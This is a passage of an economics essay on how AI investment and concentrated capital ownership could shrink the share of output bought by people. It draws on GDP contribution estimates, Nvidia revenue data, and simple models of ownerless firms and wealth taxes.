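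Ranking countries by consumption share is close to useless for judging whether machines have replaced people as customers. A low share does not show that people are poor, since the Irish are among the richer populations in Europe. It also does not show that a country's firms can ignore households, since Chinese factories and Irish drug plants sell to many families abroad. A fall from a country's own past level is better evidence, provided the analyst can trace it to investment in computing and power and rule out a change in saving, trade or tax planning.

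### How much AI has added to growth

Estimates of how much American growth in 2025 came from investment in computing and AI range from nearly all to almost none. Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software was responsible for 92 percent of GDP growth in the first half of the year, although it made up only 4 percent of GDP. Jan Hatzius, chief economist at Goldman Sachs, said in early 2026 that AI investment had added basically nothing to growth in 2025, because so much of the equipment was imported and added to the output of Taiwan and South Korea instead.

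Furman's figure is high partly because growth in that half-year was low. Firms had rushed to import goods before new tariffs, and the economy grew at a rate of only 0.1 percent in the first quarter, according to the revised figures reported in Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). Furman's category also includes office laptops and payroll software but leaves out data-centre buildings. Other categories can still contribute substantially when one contribution is large, because falling investment elsewhere and rising imports count as negative contributions. Consumer spending added 1.80 percentage points in 2025, according to BEA's *Contributions to percent change in real gross domestic product* (2026).

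*US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Boston 25 News, 2026) gives annual growth rates of 37.4 percent for information-processing equipment and 9.6 percent for software in the third quarter of 2026. A category's contribution to GDP growth is roughly its share of GDP times its growth rate. If each category made up 2 percent of GDP, in line with Furman's total, equipment added 0.75 points and software 0.19, or 0.94 of the 3.4 percent growth that BEA first reported. If three-quarters of the added equipment was imported, the total falls to about 0.38 points. The assumed shares are probably low after another year of building. Higher shares would raise both results, but imports would still remove more than half of the contribution.

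Neither method shows how the economy would have grown without AI. National Memo argues that the AI boom is taking construction workers and other resources from other investment, and notes that spending on structures other than data centres has fallen since the start of 2025. Some of that building would presumably have gone ahead without the boom. But AI has also lifted share prices, and Reuters' *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher* (2026) says that households that own shares have done much of the spending. Part of the growth in consumption may therefore depend on AI too.

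### Large contributions and small changes in the share

A category of spending can account for much of GDP growth for years while the consumption share hardly moves, because each year's growth is small compared with GDP. Suppose AI investment is 4 percent of GDP and grows by 25 percent in a year, while everything else, including the 68 percent that consumers buy, grows by 1 percent. AI investment then adds 1 percentage point to GDP growth and everything else adds 0.96. AI investment accounts for more than half of the year's growth, but the consumption share falls only from 68 to 67.4 percent.

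If the same rates continue for ten years, AI investment reaches 26 percent of GDP and consumption falls to 52 percent, even though people buy 10 percent more than at the start. Investment is unlikely to grow by a quarter every year for a decade without more sales to pay for it. But the example shows that a stable consumption share after two or three years of AI spending gives little reassurance that the share will stay stable.

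### Nvidia's customers

Company accounts can show a change in customers long before national accounts do. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips for training and running AI models, once sold mainly to video game players.

| Period | Gaming, billions of dollars | Data centres, billions of dollars | All sales, billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2020 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 10.9 |
| Year to January 2022 | 12.5 | 10.6 | 26.9 |
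| Quarter to 26 July 2026 | at most 7.2 | 89.0 | 96.2 |

Gaming made up 51 percent of sales in the first of these years and 46 percent in the second. In the latest quarter, data centres made up 92.5 percent, leaving at most 7.5 percent for products a household might buy. That remainder also includes chips for cars and design studios. The earlier gaming figures may also overstate household purchases, because cryptocurrency miners bought gaming cards in large numbers. In 2022 American regulators fined Nvidia for failing to disclose how much mining had added to its gaming sales some years before.

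The company's revenue from everything outside data centres rose from an average of about $4.1 billion a quarter in the year to January 2022 to $7.2 billion in the latest quarter. People's share fell sharply because data-centre revenue grew much faster.

The human share depends more on how data centres use the chips, which Nvidia's accounts don't show. The buyer records the chip as an investment, so if φ is 0, none of the $89.0 billion counts as human demand in the year of sale. Estimating φ for these chips requires the operators' records of computing time, split between services for people, services for business customers, and training or internal work.

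Two invented splits give some idea of the range. Suppose 10 percent of the computing goes to services that people use directly, 30 percent to business customers and 60 percent to training and internal work. If 70 percent of what the business customers make ends up with households, people are the final users of 10 + 21 = 31 percent of the computing. With a split of 40, 40 and 20 percent, the figure is 68 percent. If all of Nvidia's other sales count as human, between 36 and 70 percent of its total sales would end with people. Both estimates count training as zero, which understates the human share if the trained model later serves the public.

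Spending forecasts support the lower end of the range for now. Gartner (2026) expects the world to spend $2.59 trillion on AI this year, including $1.43 trillion on infrastructure and only $33 billion on AI models. It says technology companies and hyperscalers, the operators of the largest cloud data centres, have done most of the buying so far. These figures give little indication of who will use the servers over their lifetime. Gartner's total also appears to count some spending twice, since software companies recover the cost of their servers through the price of their software.

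### Errors and how to spot them

The largest item that no one pays for is the rent that homeowners are counted as paying themselves, roughly 8 percent of American GDP. When market rents rise, this imputed rent rises too, and the consumption share goes up without any extra sales. Removing imputed rent from both consumption and GDP lowers the mid-2026 figure from 67.6 to about 65 percent. If the gap between the two figures widens while rents are rising, that indicates this error. The headline formula also counts a new house twice, once when a builder finishes it and again through imputed rent in later years.

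When chip prices fall, the share in current prices can hide growth in the computing that machines receive, though electricity use or the number of chips installed would reveal it. When chip prices rise, the share can exaggerate that growth. National Memo reports that prices for computers and related equipment rose at a rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter, after falling for decades. Some of the growth in AI spending therefore reflects higher prices, and the current-price share overstates how many more machines firms are getting.

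Revisions change growth rates more than they change shares. BEA first put growth in the last quarter of 2025 at 1.4 percent, then at 0.7, and then at 0.5 in *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026). The annual update lowered it to 0.2 percent, as Brown reports. The same update raised growth in the second quarter of 2026 from 1.5 to 2.2 percent, according to BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). In November, BEA raised third-quarter growth from 3.4 to 4.3 percent, so any estimate of AI's contribution published in October was out of date within a month. The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) says that software led the upward revision to investment, mainly because of new data on software prices.

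The levels are steadier. The estimate of government purchases for the first quarter of 2026 was $5,418 billion in April and $5,484 billion by November, a difference of only 0.2 percent of GDP. Mixing old and new tables can still produce a false change of that size, and the usual sign is that the shares don't add up to 100.

Input-output tables go out of date quickly when an industry's customers change as fast as Nvidia's have. BEA bases its detailed tables on economic censuses held in years ending in 2 and 7, and the tables take years to finish. The detailed table for 2017 describes data centres as they were before ChatGPT existed. If companies report a very different mix of buyers but the traced share hasn't changed, the table is probably out of date. Recalculating the share with the company figures in place of the old row shows how much the outdated data affects the result.

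Free AI services can make the human share look too low. If a firm spends $100 on a data centre that only answers free questions from the public, investment rises by $100 and consumption doesn't rise, so the human share falls even though the centre serves only people. A jump in the number of users without a matching rise in household spending on software suggests this error, so surveys of use should be reported alongside the share. Adding an invented price for free answers to consumption would make the figure depend mostly on that price. AI services that firms buy as inputs don't cause this error in the national total, because their cost reaches consumption through the final product.

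### Data and AI in the 2025 System of National Accounts

The new edition of the international rulebook treats data as a produced asset when a firm uses it in production for more than a year. The previous edition treated much of the cost of collecting and organising data as an ordinary running expense. Statisticians will mostly value the data at its production cost, including the pay of the staff who work on it. Under the new edition, countries should also show AI separately within computer software.

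Counting data as an asset will lower the measured consumption share, as BEA's reclassification of software and research did. If a country finds that its firms produce data worth 2 percent of GDP that earlier accounts left out, a consumption share of 67.6 percent becomes 66.3 percent. That 1.3-point drop is more than half the range in which the American share has moved since 2011. Most countries plan to adopt the new rules around 2029 or 2030, when people will be looking hardest for signs of displacement by AI. Until a country revises its earlier figures to match, analysts will have to remove the new data assets before comparing years.

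The separate line for AI should be more helpful, because analysts now have to guess how much of software investment is AI. But the line won't show whether a model serves families or a chip factory, and it leaves out servers and buildings, which stay under their own headings. Free digital services also remain outside GDP, except for whatever advertising pays for.

The 2025 edition also gives more prominence to net measures. This is an improvement for most purposes, but the gross share should remain the headline figure for human demand because the net share can hide growth in machine upkeep.

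## What concentrated ownership does to the share

If machines did all the work, people could spend only what they received from capital or transfers, so the human share would depend on who owned the capital and how much of their income those owners consumed. The share could fall to a tenth even if people still owned every machine.

### A low share when people own everything

Suppose machines produce everything, and there are no wages, taxes or foreign trade. The capital stock is K and earns a return r after the owners have replaced worn-out machines, so income is rK. Whatever the owners don't consume becomes new capital. If capital grows at a rate g, new capital takes gK of income each year, and people consume the rest:

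C = rK − gK

C/Y = (rK − gK)/rK = 1 − g/r

Suppose capital is 1,000, the return is 5 percent and growth is 3 percent. Income is then 50, of which 30 goes to new capital and 20, or 40 percent, goes to human consumption. That share is net of depreciation. If a tenth of the capital wears out each year, gross output is 150, and the same 20 is only 13 percent of it.

How fast capital grows depends on the owners' patience. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, derive how much a household saves from its discount rate ρ and a number σ, which measures how much it dislikes uneven consumption over time. If the household has no wages, its wealth grows at the rate

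g = (r − ρ)/σ

When σ is 1, which economists call logarithmic utility, doubling consumption adds the same satisfaction at any starting level. Growth is then r − ρ, so

C/Y = 1 − (r − ρ)/r = ρ/r

An owner like this consumes ρK a year regardless of the return. The table shows the results for capital of 1,000 and ρ of 2 percent.

| Return | Income now | Consumption now | Consumption share | Growth per year | Consumption after ten years |
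|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 20 | 40% | 3% | 27 |
| 10% | 100 | 20 | 20% | 8% | 45 |
| 20% | 200 | 20 | 10% | 18% | 121 |

When the return rises from 5 to 20 percent, the share falls from 40 to 10 percent. The owners give up nothing, and ten years later they consume more than four times as much as they would at the lower return. All the investment serves their own later consumption, so Weitzman's argument for setting φ at 1 would apply.

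The size of the fall depends on σ. If σ is 2, the share falls only from 70 to 55 percent, and it never drops below half, however high the return. If σ is 0.8, the share is 25 percent at a return of 5 percent and reaches zero at a return of 10 percent. A higher return lowers the share in every case, but a forecast that the share will fall to 10 percent depends on an assumption about preferences that nobody can check for an economy like this.

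### Why the biggest savers end up with most of the capital

Owners also differ in how patient they are. Suppose two people each own 50 units of capital that return 10 percent, and one discounts the future at 2 percent a year and the other at 6 percent. The first consumes a fifth of her income, and her capital grows by 8 percent a year. The second consumes three-fifths of his, and his capital grows by 4 percent. The ratio of her capital to his doubles about every 17 years. The human share starts at 40 percent and falls towards 20, even though neither owner changes the fraction of income they consume.

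Frank Ramsey conjectured in 1928 that the most patient households would eventually own all the capital. Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, showed that a standard growth model leads to this outcome. Mitra and Sorger, in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, proved that in their version the most patient household owns everything after a finite time.

In these models, the return on capital falls as capital accumulates, until it equals the most patient household's discount rate. By then everyone else has run down their capital and lives on wages. Net investment has stopped, so people consume all net income and the net share is 100 percent, even if very few of them own capital. Concentrated ownership lowers the share only if the return stays high enough for the owners to keep investing.

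In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expect advanced automation to keep ownership concentrated. They argue that Thomas Piketty was wrong to claim that capital accumulation had always widened inequality, but that he may be right about the future. In the past, capital needed workers to use it, and a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. So when the rich accumulated capital, returns fell and wages rose, which limited inequality. Robots that need no human hands would stay useful as they multiplied, so this limit would disappear.

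The rich may also earn higher returns. Best and Dogra (2023), in *Capital Management and Wealth Inequality*, give the example of someone who can earn an extra 5 percentage points a year by managing investments full time. That is worth $50 million to a person with a billion dollars but only $500 to a person with $10,000, who would earn more from a job. Some of the fastest-growing firms are also closed to small investors. Trammell and Patel estimate that 19 percent of American corporate capital is in private firms, up from 8 percent in 2000.

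Ownership is already concentrated. According to Trammell and Patel, the wealthiest 1 percent of American households owned 54 percent of the public shares that households held in 2023, the next 9 percent owned 39 percent, and the poorer half owned 1 percent. Many families have most of their wealth in a house, which contributes nothing to building robots or running data centres.

### Objections to endless concentration

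A household's patience may change over time. Hayashi describes the division into two classes as an uneasy implication of the standard model, and points to models in which patience can change. People who become very rich might see little reason to keep saving, and their heirs might never have wanted to save.

Moll and colleagues model such reversals by having households, at random moments, consume all their wealth and start again with only their wages. These events represent owners who die without caring about their heirs or suddenly become impatient, among other ways of losing a fortune. In the automated economy with a return of 10 percent, if such owners spent 3 percent of all capital each year, they would add 30 percentage points to the human share. Fortunes lost in failed investments would add nothing, because nobody would have consumed them.

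These losses stop the biggest savers from owning everything, but automation still concentrates wealth further by raising the return on it. When Moll and colleagues simulate the automation of routine jobs since 1980, their measure of inequality among the highest incomes rises from 0.54 to 0.65, about three-quarters of the rise that Piketty, Saez and Zucman estimated from data. In a simpler version of the model, the ratio of investment to output rises by only 15 percent, for example from 20 to 23 percent. These results suggest that under partial automation, inequality can rise a good deal while the human share falls only a little.

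Trammell and Patel think that fortunes would last longer under full automation. Family trusts can stop heirs from spending their inheritance quickly, investors with the same budget could buy equally good advice from AI, and a family that spent its capital could not earn it back by working. This is plausible, but it depends on how laws and families would work in a kind of society that has never existed.

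Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, disputes the premise that labour's share of income will go to zero. Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, find that automating all tasks in the long run sends all national income to capital only under a certain condition. If people kept substantial wages, they would have income to spend even if they owned nothing.

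In *Dos Capital*, thezvi accepts that the mathematics follows from the premises but doubts that people would remain the owners. He expects the best AI investors to end up with the capital if the law lets AI systems hold property, and he doubts that existing property rights would survive if it doesn't. On this view, ρ/r is an optimistic estimate of the human share, because it assumes that every owner eventually wants to consume.

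### Firms that pay nothing to people

People could lose their place as owners without any change in the law if firms stopped paying them. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, starts from the view that firms grow mainly out of retained earnings, the profit they keep and reinvest. Adding up all firms gives

RE = F − wL − (i + δ)K − g

RE is retained earnings and F is output. Firms pay wages w for labour L, pay households dividends and interest at rate i on capital K, replace capital that wears out at rate δ, and pay net taxes g (not growth). A firm that pays out less can reinvest more. Pueyo expects competition to favour firms with no effective owners, or firms owned by other firms, whose payments to each other cancel out in the total. As i and wages fall towards their minimum, demand shrinks to little more than firms' own investment.

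Suppose two firms start with the same capital and both earn 10 percent a year. One reinvests everything, and the other pays half its profit to people who spend it. After 50 years of continuous growth, the first firm is about 12 times as large as the second. But the second has grown 12-fold and pays out 12 times as much as it did at the start. It falls behind but stays in business, unless the larger firm bids up the price of something both need, such as land or electricity.

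Shareholders can demand payouts, and they can vote out directors who refuse or sell to a buyer who will replace the management. A new firm that offered outside investors no prospect of a return could grow only from its own profits. Companies in the S&P 500 paid shareholders roughly $1.6 trillion through dividends and share buybacks in 2024.

This is a good reply where shareholders have control and want money to spend, but some may not want dividends or consumption. Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway has not paid a dividend since 1967, and in 2014 its shareholders overwhelmingly rejected a proposal to start paying one. At some technology companies, ordinary shareholders lack control because founders hold special shares that let them outvote everyone else. The reply does not apply to firms without shareholders, such as the memberless companies that Bayern thinks some American statutes allow.

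Pueyo's scenario also assumes that governments hardly interfere with markets. A state could tax ownerless firms, ban them or require them to pay out part of their profit. He expects competition between countries to make such measures difficult, and describes people who live on the profits of such firms as parasites that the system would tend to shed. The biological comparison is weak evidence, because legislators can change the laws that determine who owns a firm. The argument does show that even a few ownerless firms matter if they grow faster than firms with owners.

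### A model with three kinds of owner

A small model shows how quickly concentrated ownership could change the human share of final demand. All capital returns 10 percent a year. Ordinary households own 50 of the 100 units of capital and consume half their income. Wealthy owners have 40 units and consume a tenth of their income, and firms with no human beneficiary have 10 units and consume nothing.

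If H, W and F are the capital of the three groups (F here is no longer output), then

dH/dt = 0.05H

dW/dt = 0.09W

dF/dt = 0.10F

C = 0.05H + 0.01W

Y = 0.10(H + W + F)

At the start, income is 10 and people consume 2.5 + 0.4 = 2.9. Each group's capital grows continuously, so after t years it is the starting amount times e^(growth rate × t). For ordinary households after 50 years, that is 50 × e^2.5, or 609.

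| | Start | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary households' capital | 50 | 609 |
| Wealthy owners' capital | 40 | 3,601 |
| Ownerless firms' capital | 10 | 1,484 |
| Total income | 10 | 569 |
| Total consumption | 2.9 | 66.5 |
| Consumption share of income | 29% | 11.7% |
| Ordinary households' part of it | 25% | 5.3% |

Total consumption rises about 23-fold. Ordinary households consume 12 times as much as before, but the share of the economy's output they buy falls from a quarter to about a twentieth.

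With logarithmic utility and a return of 10 percent, a household that consumes half of its income has a discount rate of 5 percent, and one that consumes a tenth has a discount rate of 1 percent. The ownerless firm behaves like a household with a discount rate of zero. This makes it the most patient owner, and Ramsey conjectured that the most patient owner ends up with everything. In this model, the ownerless firms overtake the wealthy owners after about 139 years, and the human share goes to zero in the long run.

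The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Total share at start | Total share after 50 years | Ordinary households' part after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 29% | 11.7% | 5.3% |
| Ordinary households consume all their income | 54% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| Ordinary households consume a fifth | 14% | 11.6% | 7.0% |
| Wealthy owners consume three-tenths | 37% | 20.5% | 8.9% |
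| Wealthy owners earn 12 percent | 27.6% | 10.7% | 2.4% |
| Wealthy owners hold the firms' 10 units | 30% | 14.8% | 6.0% |
| Households' 90 units divided like American shares | 11.5% | 8.7% | 0.4% |

The ownerless firms change the share by only a few points over 50 years. The wealthy owners' saving matters more, because by then they own most of the capital. In the last row, ordinary households represent the poorer 90 percent of Americans, who own about 7 percent of the stock held by households. That row probably comes closest to a future in which AI companies earn most of the income and people's houses earn little.

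The amount of change depends only on the return multiplied by the number of years. The changes in the first table take a century at a 5 percent return and 25 years at 20 percent. Income grows 57-fold in either case, and scarce land, energy or materials might stop that growth long before then. If the return fell as a result, human owners would consume a larger part of their income, but ownerless firms would keep reinvesting and move the economy towards the machine-only economies described earlier.

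### Moving capital to ordinary households

Now suppose a government moves 2 percent of the other two groups' capital to ordinary households each year. The equations for capital become

dH/dt = 0.05H + 0.02(W + F)

dW/dt = 0.07W

dF/dt = 0.08F

| After 50 years | No transfer | 2 percent transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Total capital | 5,694 | 3,600 |
| Total consumption | 66.5 | 99.7 |
| Ordinary households' consumption | 30.5 | 86.5 |
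| Consumption share of income | 11.7% | 27.7% |
| Ordinary households' part of it | 5.3% | 24.0% |

With the transfer, capital ends up 37 percent lower and people consume 50 percent more. Consumption can rise despite the lower capital because ordinary households consume five times as much of each unit of income as wealthy owners do, and firms consume none. The wealthy consume about 63 percent less than they would have without the transfer.

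Because the transfer slows growth, total consumption is higher without it after about 101 years, although ordinary households still consume more with it. The human share declines slowly towards 20 percent because the firms' capital still grows faster than everyone else's.

The rate of 2 percent works because it roughly matches the gap between growth rates. At the start, ordinary households' capital grows by 5 percent a year and total capital by 7.1 percent. Each side owns half, so transferring 2.1 percent of the other owners' capital to ordinary households each year closes the gap. With a return of 20 percent and the same saving habits, the required transfer would be 4.2 percent.

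A one-time transfer of capital does much less. If the government took half of everyone else's capital once, at the start, ordinary households' share would jump to 37.5 percent, then fall to 13 percent after 50 years. Best and Dogra reach a related conclusion in a different model, where an equal distribution of wealth can last if nobody actively manages capital, but the arrival of even a few rich people is enough to bring inequality back.

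### Funds, dividends and taxes

The closest proposal to the 2 percent transfer is Trammell and Patel's progressive tax on capital, which they think is essentially the only way to stop inequality from growing without limit. They also suggest taxing large inheritances and adding to small ones, perhaps with a "baby bonus" for every child. The United States has started something similar, depositing $1,000 in an investment account for each child born from 2025 to 2028. With about 3.6 million births a year, that comes to about $3.6 billion a year. The richest tenth of American households own well over $100 trillion, so 2 percent of their wealth would be more than $2 trillion a year, at least 500 times as much.

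Best and Dogra favour a social wealth fund, in which a few people manage capital for everyone and all citizens receive dividends. The managers can then use the advantages of size without keeping the income. Their example is the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil revenue and has paid most residents about $1,000 to $2,000 a year in most recent years. Citizens can't sell their stake, so one generation can't spend the capital that the next will depend on.

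A publicly owned fund's effect on the human share depends on how much of its income it pays out. If the fund owned 50 units of capital in the three-owner model and paid out half its income for people to spend, the share would be the same as if ordinary households owned that capital. If it paid out only a tenth, the share would fall, as it would if a wealthy owner held the capital.

A tax-funded basic income transfers spending money instead of capital. Bond and Kremens favour one as a remedy if all income goes to capital. *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (Nayebi, 2025) derives how productive AI must be for its profits to fund a basic income without additional taxes. Suppose the government collects the same 2 percent from wealthy owners and firms but pays it out as cash that ordinary households spend at once. The human share is then 39 percent at the start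 and 33 percent after 50 years, higher than with the capital transfer. Cash raises ordinary households' consumption sooner, but in year 50 they consume 67.9, compared with 86.5 under the capital transfer, because they have not built up any extra capital.

Another proposal is to tax consumption. thezvi reports Tom Holden's argument that people care about unequal consumption, not unequal wealth, and that taking capital reduces investment. A flat tax on spending, with the money returned equally to everyone, would discourage saving less than a capital tax and could raise ordinary households' share of consumption. But it would not affect ownerless firms, which consume nothing, and it would do little to raise the total human share of final demand. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that capital would still eventually become completely concentrated.

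They also suggest requiring rich people to spend a minimum amount, much as American law requires of foundations. In the three-owner model, if the wealthy must consume 30 percent of their income rather than 10, the total share after 50 years is 20.5 percent rather than 11.7. thezvi objects that spending is hard to define and that such a rule would encourage enormous waste. The waste is a serious problem for this measure, because yachts bought to satisfy the rule would count as human demand.

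These calculations all assume that the tax does not lead owners to save less or move their capital abroad. Trammell and Patel expect moving capital to become easier under full automation, since robot factories would not need skilled workers nearby. They imagine an investor with equal capital in two countries who puts all new investment in the one with lower taxes. That country would hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after around a decade if the return is 5 percent, and after a year if it is 100 percent. They therefore think a capital tax would need international agreement, which they expect to become harder to reach.

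Governments do not have to choose among these policies yet. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) consider taxing capital and changing who owns it as possible responses to scenarios that include faster growth, lost jobs and a higher capital share. They stress that the nature, timing and size of AI's effects are highly uncertain. But a capital transfer would take decades to build up, so a government that waited until the human share had fallen would need a much larger one.

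### How much rich people save today

The three-owner model depends on the rich consuming a much smaller part of their income than other people do, and the data support this. *The Polarization of Personal Saving* combines American household surveys with administrative data and scales the results to match the national accounts. Total saving was 3 percent of personal income in 2022. The bottom half of the distribution consumed more than its income, and the bottom tenth more than twice its income. The top 1 percent consumed about a sixth of its income.

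A sixth is close to the tenth that wealthy owners consume in the model. The model's ordinary households may be too thrifty, since real households in the bottom half save nothing on average. If the model's ordinary households also spent all their capital income, their part would fall to 1 percent, as shown in the table.

But these figures sort people by their income in a single year. Retired people living on savings can appear near the bottom, and someone who has just had an unusually profitable year can appear near the top. The figures therefore probably exaggerate lasting differences in saving. People might also save more if capital were their only source of income, because they could not rebuild it by working.

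Whether wealthier households save a larger part of their income depends on how one treats rising asset prices. Using Norwegian tax records, Andreas Fagereng and colleagues found that households at most levels of wealth saved a similar part of their income, excluding gains on assets they already owned. With those gains included, the rich saved a much larger part, mainly by not selling assets that had risen in value. This matters for Pueyo's argument because shares often rise in value when firms retain their profits, and owners who hold those shares are in effect agreeing to let the firms reinvest.

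### How much the top tenth spends

The richest tenth of Americans already do about half of all consumer spending, according to a widely reported estimate by Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's Analytics. Bloomberg's *Top 10% of Earners Drive a Growing Share of US Consumer Spending* (2025) gives the figure as 49.2 percent for the second quarter of 2025, the highest since the data began in 1989. Fox Business' *America's wealthiest households driving nearly half of consumer spending* reports an earlier estimate of 49.7 percent, compared with about 36 percent three decades before.

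Official figures are about half as high. Horwich (2026), in *Have U.S. consumers gone “K-shaped”?*, reports that the top tenth accounted for 23 percent of spending in the government's 2024 household survey. A second official series, which adjusts the survey to match the national accounts, shows no growing concentration, with the share at 26.3 percent in 2000 and 25.7 percent in 2023.

The gap comes largely from the methods. Moody's infers spending from income and saving rather than observing purchases. It combines Federal Reserve data on financial assets with a survey of household wealth to estimate how much each income group saves, then subtracts this saving from the group's disposable income and counts the rest as spending. Any saving the method misses therefore counts as spending.

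Antoine Levy, an economist at Berkeley, has given a reason to doubt the result, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). He argues that the top tenth probably receives about half of all income before tax, but that these households also pay more of their income in tax and save more of it than others do. Suppose they pay 30 percent in tax and save a fifth of what remains, while everyone else pays 15 percent and saves nothing. If each group receives 50 of every 100 dollars, the top tenth spends 28 and the rest spend 42.5, so the top tenth accounts for about 40 percent of spending.

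Moody's has since adopted a tax adjustment that researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas used in their version of the estimate. Its figure for the top tenth is now just over 45 percent, according to Horwich. For the top fifth, Advisor Perspectives gives averages for the 2020s of 57.2 percent from Moody's, 56.5 percent from the Dallas researchers and 38.3 percent from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The first two share most of a method, so their agreement is weak evidence that their level is right. They still differ on the trend. Horwich notes that the Dallas version already had the top fifth at 53 percent by the 1990s, so most of the concentration is older than recent headlines suggest.

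The official figures rely on a household survey that now captures less than 60 percent of the consumer spending in the national accounts, partly because it leaves out items such as health care paid for by employers. The survey probably also misses some of what the very rich spend. BLS adjusts the top 5 percent of the spending distribution for this, then divides the spending missing from each category in proportion to what households reported. If the rich left out more than the adjustment assumes, the official figures are too low.

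The top tenth's true share of spending is therefore probably between 26 and 45 percent. The official series is better for tracking change, because it starts from reported purchases and its method is public. The Moody's series comes out sooner and is useful as an upper estimate. Zandi found that spending by the top fifth grew by 4 percent after inflation in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while spending by everyone else did not grow (Fortune, 2026).

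### Reporting the share of the bottom 90 percent

Anyone who publishes a human share should also report the share of the bottom 90 percent, because the total doesn't show how it is divided among households. In the three-owner model, the total share falls by about three-fifths in 50 years, while ordinary households' part falls by nearly four-fifths. Two economies could also have the same total share of 30 percent while the bottom 90 percent bought 27 percent of output in one and 3 percent in the other.

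The calculation multiplies consumption's share of GDP, 67.6 percent in mid-2026, by the bottom 90 percent's share of consumer spending.

| Source for the top tenth | Top tenth's part of consumer spending | Bottom 90 percent's spending as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Official series, 2023 | 25.7% | 50% |
| Moody's, revised method | just over 45% | about 37% |
| Moody's, mid-2025 | 49.2% | 34% |

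Public services for individuals add about 6 percentage points to each result, if we again count them as half of government consumption and assume everyone receives the same amount. An analyst should state the second assumption, because wealthier areas may have better schools and older people use more health care.

In the official series, the bottom 90 percent's spending was 48.6 percent of GDP in 2000 and 50.0 percent in 2020, while the older Moody's figures imply a fall from about 42 percent to 34 percent over three decades. Reporting only one series would mislead readers about how certain the trend is, so the published result should include both. Switching between them partway through could by itself make the share appear to fall by 13 points.

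BEA (2026) provides the official data and saving rate for each tenth of the income distribution. It also shows how far the highest-income and highest-spending groups overlap. In 2023, households in the top tenth for both income and spending made up 4.3 percent of all households and did 13.3 percent of the spending.

In an economy where most income comes from capital, it would be better to rank households by wealth than by income. Horwich points out that people with large fortunes can borrow against them and spend heavily while reporting little income, so some of them may appear in the bottom 90 percent today. No official American series yet ranks spending by wealth. Until one does, analysts can report the bottom 90 percent's share of household stockholdings, about 7 percent, as a rough warning of what would happen to their spending if wages disappeared.

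## How much leverage a given share gives people

A human share of 10 percent could leave people comfortable or short of land and electricity, depending on what they need to do with their money.

| What people want from their spending | What matters most |
|---|---|
| Firms that serve them | The amount they spend, compared with the cost of serving them |
| Inputs in short supply, such as land | Their share of all spending on that input |
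| Inventions that suit them | The amount they spend if research can expand, or their share if researchers and equipment are scarce |
| A threat to stop buying | Their share of the particular firm's revenue |

### Getting served

Left-handed people buy a small share of the world's scissors, but manufacturers still make left-handed scissors because enough people buy them to cover the cost. How much right-handed people spend makes no difference as long as steel is plentiful.

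Suppose human spending, adjusted for inflation, triples from 70 to 210 while total spending rises from 100 to 3,000. The human share falls from 70 to 7 percent, but if shoes cost as much to make as before, people can buy three times as many. They may also get more choice. Suppose people spend 5 percent of their money on shoes and a new factory needs sales of 4 a year to break even. The factory could not have covered its costs when total shoe sales were 3.5, but it can when they reach 10.5.

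For goods like these, the amount people spend matters and the share hardly does. This is relative disempowerment at its most comfortable.

### Bidding for a fixed resource

Now suppose there are 100 units of land, and everyone, human or machine, spends a tenth of their money on it. At first, people spend 7 of the 10 that goes to land and get 70 units. Later, they spend 21 of 300 and get 7 units. They spend three times as much as before but get a tenth as much land, because its price has risen 30-fold.

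Most goods need some land or energy, but much of their cost is other things. If human spending grows by a factor m, total spending grows by a factor M, and the fixed resource makes up a fraction a of a good's cost, then the amount people can buy changes by a factor of

m / M^a

This holds if producers can partly replace the resource with other inputs, so that its share of their costs stays the same. If they can't replace it at all, the factor is m/(1 − a + aM). In the example, m is 3 and M is 30.

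| Land's part of the cost at the start | Purchases if producers can partly replace land | Purchases if they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 times as much | 3 times as much |
| 10% | 2.1 times | 0.77 times |
| 20% | 1.5 times | 0.44 times |
| 50% | 0.55 times | 0.19 times |
| All | 0.10 times | 0.10 times |

People end up with less of a good if land makes up more than about a third of its cost, or more than about 7 percent if nothing can replace the land. The goods to worry about are therefore food, housing and anything that takes a lot of energy.

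Pueyo uses this point against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that even a tiny fraction of an astronomically large output would make people rich. Pueyo replies that a tiny relative income may buy very little if growth is in online services while food stays scarce. He cites biofuels, which compete with food for crops and contributed to recent famines. Bostrom's argument holds for goods in the top row of the table but not for those near the bottom.

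The fall from 70 to 7 percent also depends on machines spending as large a share of their money on land as people do. If machines spend only 1 percent, people's share of the land falls from 96 to 43 percent. Machines may need much less farmland than people, but they are unlikely to need less electricity.

People who own the land don't have to outbid anyone. In the model that Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, presented to economists, the owners of the fixed resource collect its rent, so rising prices could make them richer. Those without land have only their wages. His simplest version is

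Y = T^α (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1−α)

where T is the fixed resource, L_h and L_m are human and machine labour, and A_h and A_m are their productivity. If α is 0.3 and machines increase the total labour in the brackets tenfold, output rises fivefold and the human wage halves. The wage halves because each worker now has a tenth as much land to work with, and a machine can do the same job.

### Memory chips in 2025 and 2026

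In *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, an article from the Darden School of Business, Korinek points to rising prices for whatever AI needs, such as specialised labour. Memory chips are now a much clearer example.

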